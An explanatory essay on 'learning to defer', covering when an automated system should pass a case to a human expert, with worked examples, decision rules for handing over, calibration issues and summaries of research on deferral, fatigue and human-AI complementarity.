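# Can an automated system recognise the cases in which a human would do better?

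## The question and the terms it needs

Deferral means passing a case from an automated system to a human, who then decides it. Hospital software may refer a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist, a bank's scoring program may refer a loan application to an officer, and a driverless car at a blocked junction may refer the decision to a remote operator. Computer scientists study the subject under the name "learning to defer", and psychologists have compared the judgement of experts with that of formulas since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers in both fields know of many tasks on which the algorithm is right more often than the expert. Even on those tasks, the expert may be the better choice for a particular patient, loan or junction. Whether the system can identify such cases before it acts is a separate question from how well it performs overall.

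To illustrate the difference, suppose a system and a human each judge the same 1,000 cases, 900 of them ordinary and 100 unusual in some way.

| | Cases | System right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 870 | 795 |
| Unusual | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 880 |

If the system keeps the ordinary cases and hands the unusual ones to the human, together they get 870 + 85 = 955 right, 35 more than the system alone. The gain depends entirely on telling the two groups apart. If the system handed over a hundred cases at random, the total would be about 916, slightly worse than if it had kept everything. But the sorting need not be perfect. Each unusual case handed over adds 0.35 correct answers on average, and each ordinary one loses about 0.08, so the system can hand over roughly four ordinary cases for every unusual one before the gain disappears.

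The usual word for a result like 955 is complementarity, which means that human and machine together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a team error below the smaller of the two separate errors. They also point out that computing it requires the right answers, so it can describe past decisions but can't guide a new one. Two poor judges can achieve it and still make many errors together. Handing cases over is only one way to achieve it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish handing over from merging both judgements into a third. With handing over, the final answer comes from either the human or the machine, so a case that both would get wrong stays wrong.

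### Three meanings of "the human would do better"

Saying that the human would do better in a case may mean that, in hindsight, the human was right and the system wrong. Campagner and colleagues sort finished cases into eight patterns, according to whether the human, the machine and the final decision were each right or wrong, and the pattern at issue here is "human right, machine wrong". The totals in the table are consistent with anything from 35 to 80 such cases. If the two err independently within each group, there are about 69, of which some 26 are ordinary cases, where the human is less accurate on average. A selector with perfect hindsight would therefore score about 989. No system can identify these cases in advance, because it would need to have the right answers already, and then it would not need the human.

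A more modest claim is that the human has the better chance of being right, given what the system can observe about the case. In the unusual group, the human is right 85% of the time and the system 50%. The difference, 35 percentage points, is the human advantage. Among the ordinary cases it is about minus 8 points. A system can calculate this advantage beforehand if its inputs mark the case as unusual and someone has kept records of how both judges did on such cases. Handing over the unusual cases will sometimes give a worse result. On the same assumption of independence, the system was right and the human wrong in seven or eight of the hundred, but handing those over was still the correct decision given what the system could observe.

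Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found a group of this kind among 500 chest X-rays. Eight leading algorithms and three radiologists assessed the X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, and the radiologists did no better than the algorithms overall. But for 148 of the patients, every algorithm reported a collapse, and the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those in this group who had none. A hospital could identify this group from the algorithms' outputs before any doctor looked at the images.

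How much better the radiologists did is less clear. Alur and colleagues scored everyone by the Matthews correlation, which gives zero to any judge who returns the same answer for every patient. The rates they report correspond to 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without, which means the algorithms got 106 answers right and the three radiologists got 107, 97 and 107. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of five other radiologists. The study shows that the humans could draw a distinction the algorithms missed, but whether that made them the better choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapse than to report one that is not there.

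In a third sense, the phrase can mean that the human has the better chance of being right given everything that either of them can see. Suppose that in 20 of the 900 ordinary cases the human has noticed something decisive and gets all 20 right, while the system gets 8. Handing over those 20 too would raise the joint score from 955 to 967. But nothing in the system's inputs distinguishes them from the other 880, so its sensible policy is to keep them all. The system can learn from records that people often know something useful in a certain kind of case, since the human's score of 85 in the unusual group already includes whatever the human saw there, but it has to ask to find out whether the human has seen something in a particular case.

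### Side information

What the human knows or can see about a case and the system cannot is side information. A driver who passed a closed bridge this morning has it, and the satellite navigation that routes the car over the bridge does not. (The radiologists above had none in this strict sense: they saw only the X-ray, and read it differently.)

An expert can have side information and still be less accurate than an algorithm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a small model in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities and some noise. The algorithm observes only the first quantity and uses it precisely. The expert observes both, but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and judges inconsistently. For some natural distributions the algorithm is much more accurate, but the expert's judgment still reflects the second quantity,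 which no algorithm trained only on the first could recover.

The same paper offers a test for real data. It pairs patients whose recorded data nearly match, swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs at random, and checks whether the original decisions fit the outcomes better than the swapped ones. The original decisions fit better for patients who came to an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, even though the standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. So a human who is less accurate on average may still have something to add.

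Organisations sometimes create side information on purpose. In the child-protection agency described in *Better Together?* (2025), the algorithm received only a family's case history, while the workers also knew the current concerns. *Better Together?* suggests that this division may have contributed to the observed complementarity. That is plausible, but the division was part of the design and the experiment did not vary it.

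*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of the human's or the system's information as the amount it would lower the expected loss if used perfectly. The value of both together can be less or more than the sum of the two. When a doctor and a system rely on the same test results, the second opinion adds almost nothing to the first. When a disease is very rare, neither may have enough evidence alone to justify treatment, even though their combined evidence does. These values are upper limits, because people may use the information imperfectly. For example, a person who treats the system's advice as independent when both have drawn on the same evidence counts that evidence twice, and may decide worse than without the advice.

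### The reference class problem

A system has to estimate the human advantage from "cases like this one", and every case resembles others in many ways. Hájek (2007) describes the general problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. When we want the probability of a single proposition, we can classify the proposition in various ways, and its probability changes with the classification. Critics usually raise this problem against the view that probability is frequency. Hájek argues that versions of the other leading interpretations also face it, and that the versions that seem to escape it are uninformative.

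Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, repeat a well-known illustration. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of them are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians. There are no figures for Canadian scouts, because he is the only one.

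The same is true of the 1,000 cases. For an unusual case, accuracy across the whole set favours the system (92% against the human's 88%), but accuracy on unusual cases favours the human (85% against the system's 50%). Now suppose the case is also one of 20 unusual cases that arrived at night, of which the system got 14 right and a tired human 12. These results favour the system again. This narrower class is more relevant to the case, but it is so small that chance could easily explain the difference.

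The trouble remains even as the description gets fuller. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. Sam can be matched with others by age, sex, smoking, diet and so on, but each added detail shrinks the group, until it contains only Sam. This has practical consequences in medicine. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid risk models built on different factors can give the same patient very different risks, and argues that the patient may have no single true risk.

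A probability for a single case still makes sense relative to a stated body of information. Dawid considers two forecasters who work from the same information, and whose forecasts match the actual frequencies in every subset that this information allows one to pick out. In the long run, their forecasts must agree. Because the probability is relative to the information, the question of who would do better can have one correct answer given the system's information and a different correct answer given the pooled information.

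Roth and Tolbert show how to reduce disagreement between two models over large numbers of predictions. When the models often disagree, one can group the cases in which the first gives the clearly higher figure, group those in which the second does, and compare the predictions in the larger group with what happened. At least one of the models must be inaccurate on that group, and correcting it makes it more accurate. They estimate that about 34,000 data points would bring two reasonably good models to within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. This does not help with Alfred's case. A policy for handing over thousands of cases can have good statistical support while the judgement about any one of them still depends on the class chosen.

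### Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar cases

Confidence is the probability a system gives to its answer being right, such as the "80%" a phone app shows beside the name of a plant it has identified. Calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The standard example is weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which he forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for his other forecasts.

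A calibrated system may still be unable to tell which cases to hand over to a human. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a system that got 92% of its 1,000 answers right and gave each one 92% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but could not choose a single case to hand over. If it instead gave ordinary cases 97% and unusual ones 50%, roughly matching its accuracy on each group, it would still be calibrated and could find the whole unusual group. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models monitor their own reasoning, therefore treats calibration and sensitivity as separate abilities. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

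A case is unfamiliar, or "out of distribution", when it is unlike those on which the system was trained or tested, as when a voice assistant hears a dialect that was absent from its recordings. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), the danger is that systems make overconfident predictions on such inputs. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), for example, tested image models on pictures taken through microscopes and on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. The models had no label for either, and they assigned the images to many unrelated labels.

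Detecting unfamiliarity is hard, partly because many detectors instead check whether an input produces unusual internal features or a low-confidence prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that an input can be unlike the training data and produce neither. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign that a human would do better. A scan from a new kind of machine may confuse the radiologist too, and a driver who knows that a bridge is closed has an advantage even when the road is familiar to the system.

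### What the system would have to know

To decide whether to hand over a case, a system needs to know how likely it is to be right, how likely the human is to be right, and the downsides of handing over. Its confidence provides at most the first of these. A system that is 50% sure should keep the case if the human would be right only 40% of the time, but there are often few records of how humans perform on the same kind of case. Performance also varies from person to person. Of the healthy patients whom every algorithm had flagged, the three radiologists cleared between 19% and 48%, depending on the radiologist.

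Referring cases to a human takes that person's time and effort, delays the answer, and includes any training and monitoring required. Ferrario and colleagues find that the usual measures of complementarity omit these burdens. In the example, 35 extra correct answers take 100 human judgements. At ten minutes per judgement, each extra correct answer takes nearly half an hour of work, which is little for a possible tumour but a lot for a holiday photograph.

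## The rule for handing a case to a human

Weighing a human's time against the errors it prevents requires a common unit, and the cost of a single error is a convenient one. If a wrong decision costs a bank £1,000 on average and an officer's review costs £20, handing over a case costs as much as 0.02 errors. Let c be the cost of handing over a case in this unit, s the system's chance of being right in that case, and h the human's chance, with both chances given what the system can observe.

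If the system keeps the case, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong, 1 − s. If it hands the case over, the expected cost is (1 − h) + c, because the human may also be wrong and the review costs c whatever the answer. Handing over is cheaper when (1 − h) + c is less than 1 − s, which rearranges to:

h − s > c

The left-hand side is the human advantage, so the system should hand over a case when this advantage is greater than the cost of handing over. For the unusual cases in the earlier example, the advantage is 0.35, so the system should hand them over if a review costs less than 35% of the cost of an error. For the ordinary cases, the advantage is negative, so the system should keep them even if the human's time is free.

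Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when handing over a case carries no penalty, no policy using the same inputs makes fewer errors on average than the rule. Their framework also allows the penalty to vary from case to case. But the rule cannot use information that only the human can see in a particular case.

If some errors are worse than others, as a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, the system has to compare expected losses instead of chances of being right. The rule also ignores whom the errors affect. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag hateful or offensive tweets. Their classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets, while the gap for a simulated expert was 3 points. When they assigned each tweet to whichever of the two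 had the higher estimated accuracy, the gap grew to 45 points.

### Handing over when confidence is low

A simpler rule uses only the system's confidence and hands over every case in which it falls below a fixed threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for a language model that can either act on its own prediction or ask a human. Asking costs a fixed amount of labour. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and the price of an error if it is wrong, so its expected cost is 1 − s times that price. Asking is therefore cheaper when s is below:

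1 − (cost of human labour / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the threshold is 75%.

This calculation leaves out the human's own errors. Setting h to 1 in the full rule gives the same threshold, 1 − s > c, so the confidence-only rule is the full rule for a human who is always right. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the human is always right by definition, because the right answer is whatever the human prefers. That assumption is reasonable for software that picks a film for someone, but not for a diagnosis.

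The idea goes back to early work on pattern recognition, when C. K. Chow described an optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In its modern form, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that a classifier should decline to answer when the probability of its most likely answer is no higher than 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining. The rule does not depend on what happens to the case afterwards.

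*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that declining cases at a fixed penalty is equivalent to taking the human into account if the human's loss is the same in every case. So a confidence threshold can work even if the human makes mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right 88% of the time on every kind of X-ray, and handing over a case adds a penalty of c. The expected loss from handing over is then always 0.12 + c, and the system should hand over a case when its confidence is below 0.88 − c. This rule can fail when the doctor is more accurate on some X-rays than on others.

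Take two X-rays, one faint and one clear, and suppose that a review costs 0.02 errors.

| | System right | Human right | Expected cost if kept | Expected cost if handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint X-ray | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Clear X-ray | 90% | 97% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With a 75% threshold, the system hands the faint X-ray to a human and keeps the clear one, and both decisions are wrong. The expected loss for the pair is 0.62, compared with 0.45 under the full rule and 0.50 if the system never hands over a case.

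No confidence threshold can get both X-rays right, because it would have to keep the case in which the system is 60% sure and hand over the one in which it is 90% sure. A threshold of 75% assumes that a review is a quarter as bad as an error, and if it were, the system would be right to keep the clear X-ray. The review here is only 0.02 times as bad as an error, so the formula gives a threshold of 98%. The system then hands over both X-rays, with an expected loss of 0.57, which is worse than keeping both.

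Madras and colleagues give an example similar to the faint X-ray, in which a model that is unsure about melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even less accurate on them.

The confidence-only rule can fail even with an excellent human if low confidence does not pick out the cases in which the system is likely to be wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studied this in film recommendations, among other tasks. The number of ratings available, a natural measure of confidence there, worked well when the system's main problem was a lack of data about new users or films. When the problem was change over time, keeping only the cases with the most ratings improved accuracy no more reliably than keeping cases at random. Even a large number of old ratings can describe tastes that people no longer have. Measures that accounted for recency or for disagreement between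 several models did better but did not fully solve the problem.

Poor calibration shifts the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a system which overstates its chance of being right by 10 points, and uses a threshold of 75%, in effect keeps every case where its actual chance is above 65%. Language models also differ widely in the thresholds they apply in practice. Under the full rule, decisions depend on the estimated difference between h and s, so a system that overstates both by 10 points makes the same decisions as before. If it overstates its own accuracy by 10 points and understates the human's by 10, it hands over a case only when the human's advantage is at least 20 points larger than the rule requires.

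### Learning to defer

To follow the full rule, a system needs an estimate of h for each case. Madras and colleagues proposed that the system learn from examples of human decisions, and called the approach learning to defer. Their system produces an answer and a probability of passing the case on. In training, it incurs its own loss on the cases it keeps and the human's loss on the cases it passes on. Earlier methods used a fixed penalty for passing. Using the human's actual loss instead favours passing on the cases where people do better, which are not always the cases where the system does badly.

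Mozannar and Sontag turned this into a method that works with ordinary classifiers by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer, so a classifier with ten labels gets an eleventh output. For each training case, the method raises the score of the correct label and, if the human answered correctly, the score of handing over as well. Since the scores must add up to 1, raising one leaves less for the other.

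With enough data and a flexible enough model, each label's score approaches the label's probability divided by 1 + h, and the score for handing over approaches h divided by 1 + h. Because the denominators are the same, handing over scores highest when h is greater than s, the probability of the most likely label. This is the full rule with c set to zero.

For example, an unusual case might have two possible answers, each 50% likely, and the human might have an 85% chance of being right. Each answer scores 0.27 and handing over scores 0.46, so the system hands the case to the human. In an ordinary case, the likeliest answer might have a 97% chance of being right and the human an 88% chance. That answer scores about 0.51 and handing over scores about 0.47, so the system answers the case itself.

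A more obvious design trains one model to answer and another to predict whether the human will be right, then compares their estimates. Mozannar and Sontag tested this against their joint method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They simulated experts who recognised some categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. When the expert knew five categories and there were only 2,000 training images, the separate models and the expert together got 62.3% right, and the joint method got 70.1%. With the full training set, the joint method was better by only about one percentage point on average across the simulated experts.

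When data or computing capacity is limited, a jointly trained classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep, but it may then do badly on the others if no human is available.

Both designs need a record of the system's inputs, the human's answer and the true outcome for each training case. Most data sets for training classifiers don't include the answers of individual humans. Records of past human decisions do, but they often lack outcomes. For example, a bank does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The source of the true outcome also matters. If a hospital records the doctor's diagnosis as the truth, the doctor will always appear to be right, and the system will learn the confidence-only rule.

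### Few human answers and new experts

Human answers are expensive to collect. A hundred answers from one person are enough to estimate an accuracy of 85% to within about 7 percentage points. But the rule depends on how accuracy varies between cases, and if the hundred answers are split equally among ten kinds of case, the margin for each kind is roughly 20 points.

One remedy is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 photographs and only the correct labels for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a typical annotator would make a mistake, used it to fill in the rest of the answers, and trained the deferral system on all the photographs. The human and the system together got 96.3% right, compared with 95.2% for the human alone. Separately trained models got 95.1%, no better than the human, although they handed far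 fewer images to the human. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes more recent methods, including one by Nguyen and colleagues that estimates missing answers statistically and limits each person's workload.

Another difficulty is that the person on duty may not be one of those whose answers the system learned from. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to solve both problems. They simulated ten experts, each always right on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and always wrong on the other two. From a small set of each expert's answers, a model learned to predict whether that expert would label a given image correctly, and its predictions filled in the missing training data. To work with a new expert, the system needs examples of that person's answers along with the correct labels. The tests used 50 examples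 per expert, with five experts from the training stage and five new ones.

With 100 answers per expert in training, the two best versions got about 89% right, compared with 76% for the classifier alone and about 82% for the experts alone. These gains are large, but the researchers deliberately chose a weak classifier so that handing cases to experts could improve the results.

With weaker experts, who each knew only two of the ten categories, all four versions of the system did worse than the classifier alone, by between 0.9 and 12.3 points. A system that followed the full rule exactly could never do worse than the classifier, because it could always keep every case. The losses must therefore come from what the system learned. It may, for instance, have overestimated the expert.

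Madras and colleagues suggested that a system could learn from the pooled answers of many people, since people tend to have similar strengths. In Ramgolam and colleagues' tests with simulated experts who knew five categories, a system trained on pooled answers scored 3.8 points below the classifier, while the two that built a profile of each expert scored 4.4 and 4.9 points above it. The tests put pooling at a disadvantage because the experts were designed to differ. They also favoured profiling because each expert was consistently right or consistently wrong on each category. Real people are less consistent, and Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistency in the first few answers can badly affect the results.

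### Experts whose accuracy drifts

An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. An 11-point drop would outweigh the human's 7-point advantage on the clear X-ray above, so handing over that X-ray could be the right decision early in the morning but the wrong one a few hours later.

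*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a human who improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse from fatigue as more cases are handed over. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, this human starts at 70–90% accuracy, peaks at 80–100% and can fall to 40–50%. The classifier is 65% accurate, so it is usually worse than a fresh human and better than an exhausted one.

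Because people tire, the human's advantage on a case has to be larger to justify handing it over. If one more case lowers the human's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on each of the next 50 cases, it causes 0.05 extra errors on average, so the advantage has to be 5 points larger. The right decision about one case therefore depends on which cases are still to come. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained their system on whole sequences of 100 or 200 images, with limits on how many it could hand over. On all four of their image sets, it outperformed four methods that assume human accuracy is constant.

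This shows that a system can exploit human fatigue when the general shape of that fatigue is known. It is weaker evidence about real experts, because the simulated human's errors did not depend on the difficulty of the image, and the simulated human never recovered within a session.

Mou and colleagues do not assume a particular pattern of decline in the expert's accuracy. One version of their system keeps a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. Ordinary learning to defer got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% right with the three experts, and the new version got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. When they replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had actually given, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

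They also tested the method on chest X-rays, using a pattern of fatigue from a study of radiologists. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random one without it. The average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84. However, they had exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, most of the gain came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers worsened results by at most 0.36 points. That information was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it is hard to get. A deployed system can learn whether the expert was right only in the cases it hands over, and only if someone checks the answers later. If it stops handing over cases because the expert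 is tired, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered.

Mou and colleagues suggest handing over a case now and then to find out. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes such trials in a method for a changing group of experts. With some probability, the system picks at random among the possible answers and the available experts, and it learns only how its own choice turned out.

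Dang and colleagues compare the method's total cost with that of the best fixed policy of the same type, chosen in hindsight. They prove that the method's excess over that policy grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two thirds, under assumptions that include a stable relation between cases and right answers. The excess per case shrinks towards zero, but halving the guaranteed limit on it takes eight times as many cases. In many of the random trials, the patient or applicant will also get the option that the system estimates is worse for them.

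### Rare cases

Even with a good estimate of the human advantage, a system may hand over mostly the wrong cases if a human would do better in only a few. Suppose a human would do better in 100 of 10,000 cases, and a detector identifies them with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged cases, or about 8%, are ones the human should handle.

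Whether 8% is too low depends on how much a correct flag gains and a false one loses. With the accuracies from the earlier example, each correct flag adds 0.35 right answers on average and each false one loses about 0.08. The 90 correct flags therefore gain about 32 right answers and the 990 false ones lose about 83. The system would get more answers right by keeping every case, even before counting the cost of 1,080 reviews. If the human would do better on 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, the same detector would flag 1,800 cases, half of them correctly, and handing those over would add about 240 right answers.

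So a detector that is useful where such cases are common can do harm where they are rare. If there were 100 such cases in 10,000, it would need a specificity of about 96% at the same sensitivity to break even, and more if reviews are costly. A stricter detector is often better, even though it misses more of the rare cases. With 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would flag 159 of the 10,000 cases and gain about 13 right answers.

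This calculation is probably too harsh in one respect. It assumes that the falsely flagged cases are typical ordinary ones, but a detector is more likely to flag those that resemble the unusual cases, and the system may be less accurate on them too. On the other hand, 90% sensitivity and specificity are optimistic. Doku trained classifiers to find "exceptional" film ratings, those on which a recommendation model had made unusually large errors. Their AUC was 0.71 on the training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on new data that differed from it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector in the example would have an AUC of about 0.9 or higher. Film ratings are noisy, and other tasks may be easier, but the drop on new data is a problem for any detector that learns from a system's past mistakes.

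Training can also neglect rare cases, because they contribute so little to the average error. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, found this in systems that choose between specialised models, with no human among the options. In one test on small photographs, three models were meant to cover 70%, 20% and 10% of the cases, but a standard method sent only 0.04% of cases to the model meant to cover 10%.

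Cortes and colleagues changed the training so that the system needs more confidence to choose the dominant model. The least-used model's share of cases rose to 10%, but the overall error rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.7%. This small gain helps explain why ordinary training had made so little use of that model. But when they divided the same photographs among five models, one of the two that should have received 10% of the cases got 0.5%, slightly less than under the standard method.

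Collecting more human answers helps only slowly. If people answered 1,000 cases chosen at random from the 10,000, the human would do better in about ten of them. Finding such cases faster would mean selecting those in which the human is likely to do better, which already requires at least a rough detector.

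## Proofs about what a system can know of a single case

More records improve a system's estimates of s and h, but each estimate is still an average over all the cases the system can't tell apart. If the human does better in some of those cases and worse in others, the system can't use the averages to identify the cases in which the human does better.

Suppose a large group of cases have identical inputs. In half of them the human has noticed a telling fact, such as a remark the patient made on the way in, and is always right. In the other half the human has noticed no such fact and is right 60% of the time. The system is right 85% of the time in each half. The human's average is 80%, five points below the system's, so under the full rule the system keeps every case. Yet the human would do better in half of them. If the human took that half and the system took the rest, together they would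 get 92.5% right.

No rule that uses only the system's inputs can find that half. Since the inputs are identical, the rule has to treat the cases alike. It can hand over all of them, none of them, or a share q picked at random. A random share contains the usual mix of cases with and without the telling fact, so the human gets 80% of it right. The overall accuracy is then:

0.80q + 0.85(1 − q) = 0.85 − 0.05q

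This is highest when q is zero. A larger model or more training would not help, because the resulting rule would still use the same inputs. A new input would help, because the cases would no longer look identical if, for example, a nurse typed the patient's remark into the file.

Real cases rarely have identical inputs, but the argument only requires that the inputs carry no information about whether the human has noticed something. If they carry a little information, perhaps because patients with long histories mention more, the system can recover part of the missing 7.5 points.

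### Asking before deciding

The system can ask the human for input before choosing who decides, then combine that input with its own answer. In the example, if the human says whether they have noticed anything, the system can follow the human when they have and use its own answer otherwise, and get 92.5% right. It doesn't need to identify these cases in advance, only to establish that such facts turn up often enough in this group to make asking worthwhile. Asking adds 7.5 right answers per hundred cases, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each question is equivalent to less than 0.075 errors.

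How much the system gains by asking the human depends on what the human tells it. Suppose there are two possible answers, the human gives only an answer, and the human and the system err independently when there is no telling fact. They then disagree in 29 cases out of 100, and the human is right in 12 of those and the system in 17. Since the system can't tell which disagreements rest on a telling fact, it does best to keep its own answer every time, so it gains nothing by asking.

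In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a method they call learning to ask. They begin with a task that has four possible answers. The system and the expert each receive a different fact that rules out two answers, so each has to guess between the remaining two and is right half the time. No method of choosing who decides can get more than 50% right if it uses only the information the system receives. If the guesses are independent, even choosing with hindsight whichever guess was right would reach only 75%, because both are wrong in a quarter of cases. The two facts together leave only one answer, so a model that receives both is always right.

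Pugnana and colleagues use one model that works from the system's inputs alone and an "enriched" model that also receives the human's contribution, which might be an answer, a degree of certainty or a further test result. A selector decides when to ask. They prove that if the system can ask in only a certain share of cases, it should ask where the human's contribution is expected to reduce the loss most. The rule for handing over compares the system with the human, whereas this rule compares the system alone with the system after it has received the human's contribution. In the example of the telling fact, the human advantage is minus 5 points, but the benefit of asking is plus 7.5.

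They tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had checked each X-ray for four conditions, and the task was to determine whether the patient was free of all four. When the enriched model received only a simulated physician's verdict, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer, and both barely beat the physician. When the model received the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition, learning to ask did up to about 5% better than learning to defer.

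That largest gain came when the system used human input in 90% of cases, and the combination beat both the human and the machine only when it used human input in at least 95%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining human and machine judgements than for asking humans selectively. The richer input also pooled the opinions of several physicians, so some of the gain may come from consulting more doctors rather than from asking one doctor a better question.

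### Combining two calibrated judgements

Suppose the human gives a probability rather than just an answer, and the system follows whichever party is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that schemes like this can fail badly even if both parties are perfectly calibrated.

One proof covers yes-or-no questions and fixed rules that turn the parties' stated probabilities into an answer. A rule counts as reliable if, in every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. This is a low standard, but the proof shows that only rules that in effect always follow the same party meet it. Any other rule, such as averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote, will do worse than every party in some possible set of cases.

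A confidence threshold for handing over cases is also a rule of this type. In the earlier example of the faint and clear X-rays, handing cases to the human when the system's confidence was below 75% gave an average accuracy of 70%, lower than the human alone (73.5%) or the system alone (75%).

The 22 cases below, built by the method Peng and colleagues use in their proof, show how following the more confident party can fail.

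| Cases | Right answer | System's probability of yes | Human's probability of yes | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 80% | 33% | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| 2 | No | 33% | 80% | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | Yes |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives a probability of yes of 80% in ten cases, eight of which are yes, 33% in three cases, one of which is yes, and 100% in nine cases, all of which are yes. Alone, each gets 19 right. The rule gets only 18 right because it produces a yes in the four cases where one party gives 80% and the other gives 33%, and the right answer in all four is no.

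The 80% is accurate as an average over ten cases, but not for the two in which the other party gives 33%. Settling a disagreement requires knowing how often a party is right at a given confidence level *when the other party disagrees*, and calibration does not provide this.

The general proof works the same way. A rule that does not always follow the same party must overrule each party for some combination of probabilities. For each party, Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which overruling that party is a mistake and the rule does no better than either party. The top three rows are the set for the human, who gets 10 of those 11 cases right while the system and the rule each get 9. The bottom three rows are the set for the system. Over all the cases, the rule is less accurate than both the human and the system.

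The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that such rules usually fail. In another hospital, the answer might be yes in most of the cases with probabilities of 80% and 33%, and following the more confident party would work well there. But the two probabilities alone aren't enough to tell which hospital one is in.

The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because it is then right in all such cases, whatever anyone else believes. A reliable rule can therefore follow the system by default and let the human overrule it when the human is certain. In the example, the human who has noticed a telling fact is certain, so the rule gets the full 92.5%. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the figure may be far too high in the cases where the other party disagrees. Certainty is also hard to verify. If someone has given 300 "certain" answers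 and all were right, their true error rate could still be about 1%.

Records of how the two parties do together offer a more general solution. In the 22 cases, the answer is always no when the probabilities are 80% and 33%, so a rule based on such records would get every case right. Learning to defer relies on these joint records. Other successful methods assume that the parties err independently. Under that assumption, a majority vote of three jurors who are each right 70% of the time is right about 78% of the time. But the assumption is doubtful for a doctor and a system trained on doctors' diagnoses.

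Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers. The result also depends on scoring by the number of right and wrong answers. If the score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, an average of the parties' probabilities never does worse than the worst party.

### When the combination beats both

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no tasks and under a broad class of scoring methods, no figure between the human's estimate and the system's, such as their average, can beat the better of the two in a single case. For example, if the right answer is yes and the two estimates of its probability are 60% and 80%, every figure in between is further from the truth than 80%.

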